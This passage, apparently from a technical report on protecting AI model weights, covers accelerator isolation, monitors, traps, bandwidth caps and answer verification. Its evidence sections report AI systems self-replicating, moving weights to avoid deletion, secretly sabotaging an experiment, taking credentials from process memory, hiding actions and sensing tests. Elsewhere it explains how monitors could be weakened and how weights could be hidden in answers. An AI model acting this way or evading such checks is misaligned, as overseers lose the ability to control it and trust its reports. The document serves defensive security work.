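Newer accelerators close part of this gap with features such as NVIDIA's confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's 2023 description, this mode turns off the H100's performance counters so that an attacker can't use them to infer secret data. A separate mode for developers turns them back on but removes the protection. The disabled counters may include some that a volume rule needs, so an owner should check which ones still work. The software inside the virtual machine could count transfers itself, but only those it handles.

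Thiergart and colleagues name three remaining gaps between commercial accelerators and Level 5:

- The memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment on the CPU, so a flaw in the CPU's protection can expose the accelerator.
- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats that their products address.
- Current products don't prevent "composition attacks", which combine operations that are each legitimate to leak data.

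Composition is the hardest of these gaps for a memory monitor to cover. Multiplying by a weight matrix and copying an answer to the host are both part of normal service. If the host can choose the order of these operations and the addresses they use, it may be able to make approved programs write weights where an answer should be. Those programs are allowed to read the weights, so a reader rule would not flag them. A volume rule might detect the extra output, and the draft's cap on outgoing bandwidth would slow the leak.

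The draft standard would make the accelerator its own security domain. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host couldn't override this even with administrator rights. It would run only signed code, including the individual programs for each mathematical operation. Accelerators would authenticate each other without relying on the host and encrypt the links between them. Tamper protection would cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, and might erase sensitive data if it detected an intrusion.

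The rule on memory isolation requires the accelerator to block the host, but doesn't require it to report the attempt. A report would be valuable because a refused read of the weights has few innocent explanations, and the host's operator couldn't stop the chip from recording it. Owners who want this feature should probably ask for it now. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security hardware takes years to develop, and they consider it an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

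### Isolation controlled by the accelerator

The draft cites one research system that addresses two of these gaps. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that a model's owner doesn't have to trust any part of the host, including its CPU. Most of the team worked for Huawei, which gave them unusual access to the chip's firmware.

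The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into accelerator memory and signals the accelerator to start. The accelerator's firmware then removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the working space. Decryption can begin only after the firmware's memory manager confirms this step. If the step fails, the accelerator stops. The firmware encrypts the model's answer before giving the host access to the memory that holds it. The host never has access to a region of memory while it contains unencrypted weights.

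To prevent composition attacks, the accelerator also checks the list of tasks that the host has prepared. Before sending out the model, the model's owner uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for the sequence of programs that the model should run. The accelerator has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation on the programs it receives. A second code, made with the user's key, covers the programs' starting addresses. If the host has added, removed, replaced or reordered a program, the codes don't match and the weights stay encrypted. The firmware also tracks which memory regions hold data sent in by the host, and blocks attempts to copy them back out.

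Dhar and colleagues tested the system on language models with up to 13 billion weights. It generally slowed the larger models by less than 0.1% during use. A small model with 125 million weights ran 16% slower with an input of 50 tokens, but only 0.91% slower with about 2,000, because the fixed delay from encryption made up a smaller share of the total time. The researchers processed one request at a time and expected slightly more overhead with larger batches.

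Start-up takes longer. Removing the host's access took 2.47 microseconds per 4 KiB page, and decryption ran at up to 6.1 GB per second. For one accelerator's share of the example model, this would add about 75 seconds for the pages and 20 seconds for decryption, a small delay for a server that runs for weeks. The same figures imply about 12 extra seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, which took 26 seconds to load, but the researchers reported no measurable difference for models of that size. Perhaps some of the work overlaps with loading, or large regions take less time per page.

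The system provides strong isolation but no alarm for unauthorised reads. It blocks debugging and profiling commands on the accelerator, as other trusted environments do, so an outside monitor can't observe what happens there. The security analysis is informal and excludes side channels and denial of service. The system also wasn't tested with a model spread over several accelerators, although the example model would need several.

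The task check suits a fixed sequence of operations. A busy service may change its sequence as requests arrive, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need even more freedom. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such checks are feasible for real workloads. As an alternative, they propose combining many operations into a few larger programs and verifying that these can't leak data, alone or together. This wouldn't require help from the chip's manufacturer, but it would make the owner's software more complex.

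### Physical attacks on attestation

All of these designs depend on the hardware's signature being genuine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the CPU environments that produce such signatures. Each used a device costing about $50 to $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys that let the researchers forge attestations. TEE.fail worked on recent servers with DDR5 memory and affected both Intel and AMD processors. It also showed that the stolen keys could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential mode, which relies on the CPU.

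An operator with a forged attestation could present an ordinary machine as a protected one running the approved monitor. The key server would release the key, and the owner could keep receiving valid signed messages from a monitor that no longer guarded anything. In the earlier calculation, s would rise to nearly 100% for that operator.

Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. An owner can make such attacks harder by keeping servers in locked, monitored rooms and releasing keys only to chips it has registered there. These precautions help most when the owner runs the building. If the suspected thief runs it, the owner must rely on a third party to guard the servers.

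## Judging the monitor when the model can run code

Physical attacks on attestation need a person with access to the hardware. A model can also threaten the security of its own weights once a laboratory lets it run commands and write software.

At each step, the inference program multiplies numbers by the model's weights and produces another token of text. Although this calculation uses the weights, it gives the model no way to look up the number at a particular memory address or copy a file. If the text contains a command, a separate program called an agent harness has to recognise and run it. The commands the harness can run are the model's tools, and the model can access only what those tools can.

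In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the research group Palisade asked models to break into other computers and start working copies there. Claude and GPT couldn't copy themselves because models accessed through an online interface can't access their own weights, as The Decoder explains. The researchers had them install Qwen instead, an Alibaba model whose files anyone can download.

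What a memory trap can reveal about a model depends on where the model's tools run and who wrote the code that reads the weights.

### Tools on another machine

A laboratory can run the model's commands in a sandbox on a different server from the one that holds the weights. A command that reads memory there reads only the sandbox server's memory, so the traps on the server with the weights correctly do not trigger.

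An alarm on the serving machine would be serious in this arrangement, because the model's commands should have no way to run there. A person could have caused the same fault, so investigators would have to compare the time of the alarm with the log of the model's commands before concluding that the model was responsible. After a break-in, the traps remain useful only if the model hasn't gained administrator rights.

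A break-in may not involve the serving machine's memory. In Palisade's test, the models had to find a security flaw, steal login details and transfer the files they needed, according to Euronews (2026). A model that obtained login details for both the stored weights and their key could copy itself in much the same way without triggering a memory trap. When the model's tools run on another machine, the storage and key-server logs are therefore at least as important as the memory monitor.

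### Tools on the machine that holds the weights

Sometimes the tools run on the same machine as the weights. A small company may have only one suitable server, or an engineer may start an agent on a serving machine to debug a crash. Memory traps are most useful in these cases. Each command normally runs in a separate process that isn't on the list of approved readers and has no reason to touch a decoy, so a trap would reveal any attempt to read the weights.

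A process can also ask the kernel to copy memory from another process, as debuggers do. The kernel makes the copy through its own mapping, so a watchpoint on the serving program's addresses may not fire. The monitor should so log the request itself. An owner can also configure Linux to refuse these requests.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, an unsigned wiki that summarises the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), the model obtained login credentials by inspecting the memory of running processes. The model took credentials rather than weights, but a monitor for weight theft would have to notice the same kind of request.

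All of this assumes that the commands run without administrator rights. Agents often receive those rights so that they can install software, and the traps are then no more reliable than against a human administrator. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Mythos Preview, excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the company's security claims. These are insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally receives relatively sensitive internal access. If an agent had access to the serving machines, it would have the powers of such an insider.

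### Code that the model wrote

A laboratory can keep a model's tools away from the weights and still run code the model wrote beside them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and the company considers it conservative because its method misses some of the lines Claude wrote. It covers the whole codebase, so it doesn't show how much of the serving or security software Claude wrote.

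Suppose some of this code copied the weights. The read would come from the serving program, which is on the list of legitimate readers. That program already reads the weights at every step, and copying them might not add any reads, because when the program multiplies by a weight, it already has the number in the processor and can also write it somewhere else. A trap would report the same process and address as in normal work.

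A rule based on the reader's identity can't separate the two cases. In general, a monitor's report changes the odds of theft as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report during a theft / chance of the report during normal work)

If the approved program does the reading in both cases, the two chances are equal and the fraction is 1. An owner who put the odds at one in 1,000 before the report should leave them unchanged afterwards.

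Decoys don't help much either, because code can use the serving program's tensor list to avoid them. They would catch only careless code that copied whole regions of memory. The volume rule is the most useful of the three because copying differs from normal work mainly in where the data goes, provided that the serving code can't alter the counters. Even then, a small leak made up of authorised operations can look like ordinary output.

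The code may also run weeks after the model wrote it, when no agent is active on the machine. Investigators who check only what the model was doing at the time of an alarm would find nothing. They would need the history of changes to the serving program, including who or what proposed each one.

If the model also maintains the monitor, it can change the list of approved readers, the alarm threshold or the handler. It could weaken the monitor this way without intending to steal the weights. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to reduce false alarms, and the agent might do so by exempting a program that should still be monitored.

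### Evidence that models seek weights

Tests show that AI agents are rapidly getting better at replication. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in around 5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. The Qwen models, which copied their own weights, succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts.

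The researchers told the models to replicate in an isolated test network, so these results show what the models can do when asked. Palisade points out that a frontier model acting on its own would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised hardware to run them. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known hacking methods.

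Other tests examine what models do when not directly told to copy anything. *Signals in the Noise* cites research by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the numbers needed for an experiment with zeros. The run appeared to succeed, and the model disclosed the change only when the testers asked about it directly. Several other models also made unauthorised changes, but disclosed them.

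The second experiment concerns sabotage rather than theft, but it is relevant to model-written code because the altered program ran with no visible sign of a problem. Neither study measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in service. Researchers inferred from Mythos Preview's internal activity that it suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

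The evidence from real use suggests recklessness more than a plan to escape. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions and took potentially damaging actions to get past a technical obstacle, usually openly. In fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million, the company's monitoring found that the model was dishonest about these actions or tried to make them harder to notice. A busy service produces many millions of completions, so this could still happen repeatedly, and the figure includes only what the monitoring detected.

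Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had hidden goals that would lead it to steal its weights. If the model did try, the company expected the attempt to be an extreme workaround during a difficult task, such as one that an outside server would make easier. It considered its weight security and other blocking measures only a weak mitigating factor, and relied more on the model's apparent lack of motive. It also judged that the model would struggle to keep a copy of itself running outside undetected. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

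No laboratory appears to have reported a model copying its own weights out of a production system. On present evidence, owners therefore have more reason to prepare for an agent that oversteps while doing its job than for one that plans an escape. In either case, an unauthorised process that reads a decoy causes the same fault.

### Weight enclaves and signed code

The simplest precaution is to run the model's tools on separate machines. The draft Level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds this separation into its network design. It puts systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training, inference and interpretability research systems, in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and is isolated within a larger network that has no outside connections. Experiments that models write and run stay outside the enclaves, in restricted environments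 on the larger network.

Inside an enclave, machines run only software the laboratory has tested and signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so neither an engineer nor an agent can type a command and run it immediately. Traps are most useful when an agent's tools run beside the weights, and these rules prevent that. A monitor would still be worthwhile, because any read by an unlisted process would mean one of the rules had failed.

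The ban slows legitimate work such as debugging. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours by testing one change at a time. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. If those jobs had been running in an enclave, each new test program would have needed approval and a signature first.

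Signatures also offer little protection against code that a model wrote for approved use. A valid signature shows that the laboratory accepted the program and that nobody has changed it since. If the reviewers missed a function that leaks weights, the program will still pass the signature check.

The draft's last barrier is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, regardless of who wrote the code. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact rate. Their approach assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. For the example model, the table shows limits just high enough for the answers of one, ten or 100 servers like the earlier one, which produced 12,800 bytes of answers per second.

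| Limit for the whole enclave | Time to send all 1 TB | Time to send 144 GB, if the weights compress as well as in Brown and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 KB per second (one server) | 2.5 years | 130 days |
| 128 KB per second (ten servers) | 90 days | 13 days |
| 1.28 MB per second (100 servers) | 9 days | 31 hours |

These times assume that stolen data takes up the entire allowance, which would stop the service and attract attention. A leak that used a tenth of the allowance would take ten times as long, but with 100 servers that is still only 13 days for the compressed weights. The limit therefore protects an enclave used for a small amount of internal research much better than one that serves many public users.

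Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the output small. An enclave could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send out only a general plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. A memory trap would not detect signals sent through the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to vary those emissions to send hidden signals.

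The draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but this revision contains no measures specific to such models. Thiergart and colleagues explain that defences against hostile states largely overlap with those needed against misaligned models, and that later revisions will probably address the threat more directly. This reasoning is convincing for isolation and bandwidth limits, which work regardless of who is attacking, but less so for code. A foreign agency has to get its software past the laboratory's checks, whereas the laboratory asks the model to write software.

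### Reviewing the code

This leaves much of the work to code review. Anthropic's staff review changes before merging them into shared code, and a separate Claude model checks for bugs, security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. The company also runs automatic tests of security rules. For example, a test checks that two machines can't exchange network traffic if they aren't supposed to. According to the April report, coverage is better for infrastructure than for research code, which engineers don't always merge into the main codebase.

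Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on past failures and estimates that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. If the reviewer had the same one-in-three chance of catching each harmful change, a leak that needed one change would pass 67% of the time, and a leak that needed three would pass 30% of the time, assuming the reviews were independent. Real performance could be worse, because those bugs were accidents that nobody had tried to hide.

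A Claude reviewer is not fully independent of a Claude author, because two models with similar training may overlook the same flaw. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that code can contain text designed to mislead a language model that reviews it. A reviewer model from another developer would be less likely to share the author's blind spots, but it might still be misled by such text.

Human reviewers are more independent, but there are too few of them. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. A laboratory could ease this by reserving the closest human review for the small part of the software that can read weights and send data out. Anthropic's planned loader would suit this approach because it would keep that access in one small program. Reviewers could then concentrate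 on every place where the program writes data, since its reads of the weights look the same in honest and dishonest code.

### A monitor the model can neither change nor read

The monitor should have its own code repository and signing key, which agents cannot access. People should write the monitor's code, or at least check every line. This would be a small exception even at a company where a model writes most of the code, because a monitor can be far smaller than the serving software.

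It also helps if the model can't read the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of internal agents relies significantly on secrecy. Most agents are told nothing about the monitoring and are generally bad at guessing how it works. This protection weakens if a model helped write the monitor or saw its code during training, so a laboratory should keep the monitor's source code and alarm records out of training data.

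A better design would still work if the model had read the code. The monitor could choose its decoy pages, or its changing sample of real weights, using random numbers generated when it starts. The code would then reveal how the monitor chooses pages but not which pages it had chosen. The numbers would have to stay secret, like the random seed in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests.

The monitor also needs to work the first time. Anthropic argues that a model which took up harmful behaviour would probably try more than once, giving Anthropic's monitoring several chances to catch it. If a model has many good opportunities and decides independently whether to act on each, the chance of exactly one attempt is at most about 37%, reached when the model averages one attempt. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely to make either no attempt or at least two.

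But the chance of no attempt at that rate is also about 37%, so among the cases with any attempt, 37 out of 63, or about 58%, involve only one. At lower rates, the share is higher. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model would tune its rate so precisely. Engineers can undo the damage from many kinds of sabotage even if they discover it late, but they can't get stolen weights back. Anthropic lists weight theft among the attacks that can do great damage quickly.

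Even a monitor the model can't touch will record an approved program's reads as approved. To detect a leak through model-written code, the monitor needs a separate measure of how much data the program should be sending. A billing system outside the serving program's control could supply this by counting the tokens users receive. At four bytes per token, the server in the earlier example should send about 1.1 GB a day. If the monitor tolerated a 10% difference, a leak within that margin would take about three and a half years to send 144 GB from one server. The same code usually runs on many servers, so the owner should add up the unexplained bytes across all of them.

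## Testing the monitor and responding to an alarm

An owner can test a whole monitor the same way as a single watchpoint, by reading guarded memory on purpose and checking whether the alarm arrives. The draft Level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a government control that calls for exfiltration tests, but it doesn't set how often to run them. Nobody appears to have published a test procedure for memory that holds AI weights, so an owner would have to design one based on how the hardware works.

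### Planting harmless reads

The tester first puts a block of random numbers in memory near the weights and guards it the same way as the weights. A copy of this block is worthless, but reading it triggers the same hardware and software as reading the real weights.

The tester then reads the block through every path in the coverage table that software can use. For example, an ordinary program loads from it, a second program maps the same memory at another address, a network card fetches it by DMA, and the accelerator's copy engine moves a similar block to the host. These reads can't imitate a probe on the bus, so the owner would test the physical sensors instead, perhaps by opening a server's case. For speculative reads, the owner can only check that the security updates are installed.

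Before each test, the tester writes down the expected result. For example, a guard page should catch the ordinary program but not the copy engine, whose activity should show up in the transfer counters. An unexpected alarm matters as much as a missing one, since either means the owner has misunderstood the machine.

Each path needs tests at several speeds. A single load checks the trap. A burst at full speed shows whether the handler or log loses events when many arrive at once. A slow copy, such as 1 MB per second for a day, shows whether the volume rule adds up small transfers over a long enough period.

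The tester should also repeat the reads as an ordinary user, as an administrator and from the hypervisor, if the owner controls it. In one of the administrator tests, the tester should turn off the traps before the read, to check that someone notices.

For every planted read, the tester records when the read happened, when the handler started, when the alarm reached another machine, and when a person responded. The response time means little if the people on duty expected the test, so most tests should be unannounced. One manager should hold the schedule so that a planted read doesn't shut down the service.

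The owner should repeat the tests after every change to the driver, firmware, kernel or memory layout. A new driver could map the weights in a different place, and a restart could put the IOMMU back into pass-through mode.

### How many tests are enough

Even if all n tests raise an alarm, the monitor may still miss some reads. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Showing that the monitor detects at least 95% of reads takes 59 tests without a miss, and showing 99% takes 299.

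Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use the same kind of bound for false alarms. Their method calibrates seven types of event on 125 honest responses and allows a total error of 0.5%. Even if an event never occurred in those responses, the upper estimate of its rate would be 5.6%. A short period without alarms is therefore weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

Running the test once on each of 299 randomly chosen servers is better than repeating one read 299 times on the same server. A working trap normally fires every time, so misses are more likely to come from differences between servers, such as old firmware or a changed start-up option. Testing across servers also gives an upper limit on the share of servers on which that path is unguarded. The servers can run their tests at the same time, so even the slow copy takes only a day.

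### A signed heartbeat

A test shows only that the monitor worked that day, so between tests the monitor can send the owner a signed heartbeat message, for example every minute. The message would contain a sequence number, the time and a hash of the trap settings. It should also include a random number that the owner has just sent, so that nobody can record old heartbeats and resend them.

The random number could also select a test page. A small program would read that page, and the handler would sign the heartbeat only after the trap had fired. Each heartbeat would then test every step from the memory read to the signal reaching the owner. As with alarms, this works only if the operator cannot access the signing key.

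Networks sometimes lose messages, so the owner has to decide how many missing heartbeats should trigger an alert. Suppose one message in 1,000 gets lost at random.

| Missing heartbeats in a row before an alert | False alerts a year on one server | False alerts a year on 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 526 | 526,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 525 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

Waiting for three missing heartbeats is practical for a large fleet and delays the alert by about three minutes. In practice, heartbeats are often lost in groups, such as when a switch fails, so the owner should also check whether neighbouring servers have stopped sending them.

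A minute is still long enough for someone to turn the traps off, copy the weights, and turn the traps back on before the next heartbeat. The heartbeat should therefore include a count of all changes to the trap settings, stored where the operator can't reset it.

### What an assessor should ask for

An outside assessor, such as an auditor or a government body, can't repeat every test, so the owner should keep a record that lets the assessor judge the monitor.

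| Entry in the test record | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Driver, firmware and kernel versions, with a hash of the trap settings | Whether the owner tested the set-up that is now running |
| Expected result for each path, with the date the tester wrote it down | Whether the owner understood the machine before the test |
| Hits and misses for each path, speed and privilege level, with the number of servers | The detection rate and how certain it is |
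| Median and longest delay, including the time until a person responded | Whether the response is faster than a theft |
| Share of tests that were unannounced | Whether the delays are realistic |
| Alarms outside the tests, with the cause of each | The false-alarm rate |
| Gaps in the heartbeat, with explanations | Whether the monitor was off at any time |
| Paths without a test, with reasons | Which thefts the monitor might miss |

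The assessor should also pick a few servers and watch the tests there. A record with no misses would be suspicious, because some paths raise no trap.

### Two seconds to copy, hours to send

A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, the fastest common link between an accelerator and its host, carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. At that speed, copying one accelerator's 125 GB share of the example model takes about two seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, decide what it means and stop the copy in that time.

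Software can sometimes stop the copying, because a guard page's handler can end the program immediately. If a program copied an idle set of weights guarded by 64 decoys, it would have taken about 15 GB on average, or 1.5% of the model, before the handler ended it. If the handler instead sent the alarm to another machine and waited one second for a decision, any other threads in the program could copy another 64 GB. Transfer counters are slower than traps because they report totals. If the monitor reads them once a second, up to 64 GB can pass before it can check the total against the limit.

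The response must therefore focus on keeping the copy from leaving. The owner can automate several actions to do this. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how such systems usually work, since there seem to be no published measurements for an AI service.

| Action | Time to take effect | What it stops | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the reading program | Under a millisecond in the handler | The rest of the read | An approved job has to start again |
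| Lower the outbound limit | About a second | Fast sending | Slower answers at busy times |
| Close the server's outbound links | About a second | Sending from that server | Its users lose service |
| Close the whole site's outbound links | Seconds | Sending from any server on the site | All users lose service |
| Revoke keys | Seconds to minutes | Further decryption of stored weights | Little, until a server has to restart |
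| Halt the machine | About a second | Everything on that server | Lost requests, a full reload and the loss of evidence in memory |

Revoking keys prevents the thief from decrypting another copy of the weights and does little harm if the alarm is false, but it doesn't protect weights that are already unencrypted. Halting the machine doesn't affect a copy that the thief has already moved to another server, and it destroys the contents of memory, which investigators may need. They could save those contents first, but the saved file would contain the weights and need the same protection.

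Closing the whole site's links also protects copies on other servers, but the downtime from false alarms rises quickly with the number of servers. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers, each with one false alarm a year, and checking an alarm takes ten minutes. If the monitor closes only the affected server's links, each server is offline for ten minutes a year. If it closes the site's links every time, all users lose service for 167 hours a year, or 1.9% of the time. A reasonable compromise would be to isolate the server automatically and close the site's links only if a person or a second signal, such as a jump in traffic from another server, confirms the alarm.

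*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar gradual response for thefts that hide weights in a model's answers. The provider first slows down the users or machines involved, then isolates machines that keep producing suspicious output. Staff contact the users, who may have an innocent explanation, and treat alerts from several separate systems as a larger incident. Slowing down an account works only if its owner can't open another, so the paper also recommends identity checks.

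### How compression shortens the delay

A permanent limit on outbound traffic gives people time to respond. At 1 MB per second, sending the uncompressed example model takes 11.6 days. Compressing it 16-fold would reduce that to 17 hours, and compressing it 100-fold would reduce it to less than three hours.

These ratios come from a January 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, who claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". Companies normally compress models in ways that let them still run quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that doesn't run well at first and repair it later through further training.

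The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After decompression, the researchers trained the smaller of their two main models on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training.

| Model and original score | Bits per weight after compression | Score after retraining | Score with AQLM, a leading method for running compressed models |
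|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5% | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5% | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | About 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The scores are from the same multiple-choice test as before, on which guessing gives about 25%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so nearly all of the ability came from the compressed weights rather than the extra training.

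The evidence for 16-fold compression is reasonable for the smaller model, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost 22 percentage points at about 1.5 bits, but it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, so the study doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more training.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight and found that the weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't fully test what the compressed model could do.

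The study's weights had 16 bits each before compression, while the example model's have 8. Compressing the example model 16-fold would leave half a bit per weight, slightly less than in the study's most extreme test on the small model.

| Compression of the example model | Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 TB | 11.6 days | Not needed |
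| 7-fold | 1.15 | 144 GB | 40 hours | Small loss on a model with 1.5 billion weights |
| 16-fold | 0.5 | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | Moderate loss on the same model at 0.58 bits |
| 100-fold | 0.08 | 10 GB | 2.8 hours | Only the numerical error, down to 0.1 bits |

An owner should probably plan for 17 hours, though better methods might reduce that to three. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would add at most about two hours to the 17.

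### The exfiltration formula

Brown and colleagues estimate how long a thief would need to send the weights hidden in answers to fake user accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the owner has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

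The researchers base their estimates on a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. They assume 32-fold compression, 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of 10% and a 0.1% daily chance of detection.

| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression | Thief's chance of success, without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
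| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |

The study's threat model excludes hardware security measures, so its chance of detection doesn't account for a memory monitor. An owner could include one in the estimate by multiplying the thief's chance of success by the monitor's chance of missing the read. With a monitor that detects 95% of such reads, the thief's chance of success would fall from 83% to about 4%. This assumes that the alarm gets through and that the owner stops the theft before all the weights have been sent. The owner has months to do this in the text-only case, but less than four days with images.

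The formula also assumes that the daily chance of detection is the same no matter how fast the thief sends data, a weakness Brown and colleagues acknowledge. And it leaves out the computation that compression requires on the compromised server, which could itself attract attention.

### A cap that doesn't depend on detection

A limit enforced by software is only as secure as that software, so the draft Level 5 standard has hardware enforce its cap on data leaving a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent weight theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

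The cap should be lower than the compressed size of the model divided by the time needed to respond. If investigators need 24 hours, the example model requires a cap below 723 KB per second for a 62.5 GB copy, or below 116 KB per second for a 10 GB copy. If the cap has to work without any detection, the owner should replace the 24 hours with the time until the model loses its value, perhaps a year or more. For the 62.5 GB copy, a year gives an upper limit of about 2 KB per second.

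The cap suits a service only if its legitimate output is small compared with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls if it isn't. The number of users a cap can support depends heavily on the type of output. Brown and colleagues' estimates of daily use imply that a cap of 1 MB per second is enough for the following numbers of users.

| What each user receives per day | Users that 1 MB per second can serve |
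|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 2.9 million |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | About 2,800 |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 75 |

A company that offers speech or video could keep the cap low by running the language model in the enclave and generating the audio and video on separate servers. Brown and colleagues suggest this separation.

Larger transfers have to leave the enclave on encrypted drives, so the owner must guard and count those drives as carefully as it guards the network link. The test programme should also include the cap. A tester can try to send random data faster than the cap allows and measure how much arrives.

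### Checking the model's answers

A capped link still has to carry answers, and a compromised server can hide weights in them. Rinberg and colleagues detect this by repeating requests on a trusted server and comparing the answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues later built on this method. A number called the seed determines the random choices in an answer, so a second run with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer.

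The researchers define the problem as a game between an attacker and a checking rule called the warden.

1. The attacker chooses a method for hiding and recovering data.
2. The game draws a random string of n bits, which represents the weights, and a random seed.
3. The attacker's program on the server knows both and writes an answer.
4. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
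5. The attacker's partner outside tries to reconstruct the string from the answer, and wins only if every bit is correct.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and the attacker's chance of winning is at most ε higher than it would be by guessing. In one version of the game, the partner outside also knows the seed, which makes the attack easier.

The service records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. The server can process a whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, which is typically three to five times more efficient. Checking 1% of the traffic would therefore add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computation. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, 460 random checks would include at least one of them with 99% probability, by the same calculation as for decoys.

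Small rounding differences between runs complicate the comparison because they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one changed token in 41% to 87% of answers from honest servers, depending on the model. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each token would be if the server were honest, given the seed and normal rounding. They call an unlikely token suspicious if it was among the model's top choices before the random draw, and dangerous if it wasn't.

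The check limits how much data an answer can carry. A position where the check would accept m different tokens can carry at most log₂ m bits. It carries nothing if only one token is acceptable, and could carry about 16 bits if there is no check.

The team tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an attacker to sending less than 0.5% of the data they could send without it. A theft that would take one day without the check would therefore take more than 200 days.

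The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. At 3,200 tokens a second, the example server would falsely flag about 2.8 million tokens a day at a 1% rate and 28,000 at 0.01%. Both are far too many for a single flagged token to raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each service to combine the results, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' running score addresses that problem.

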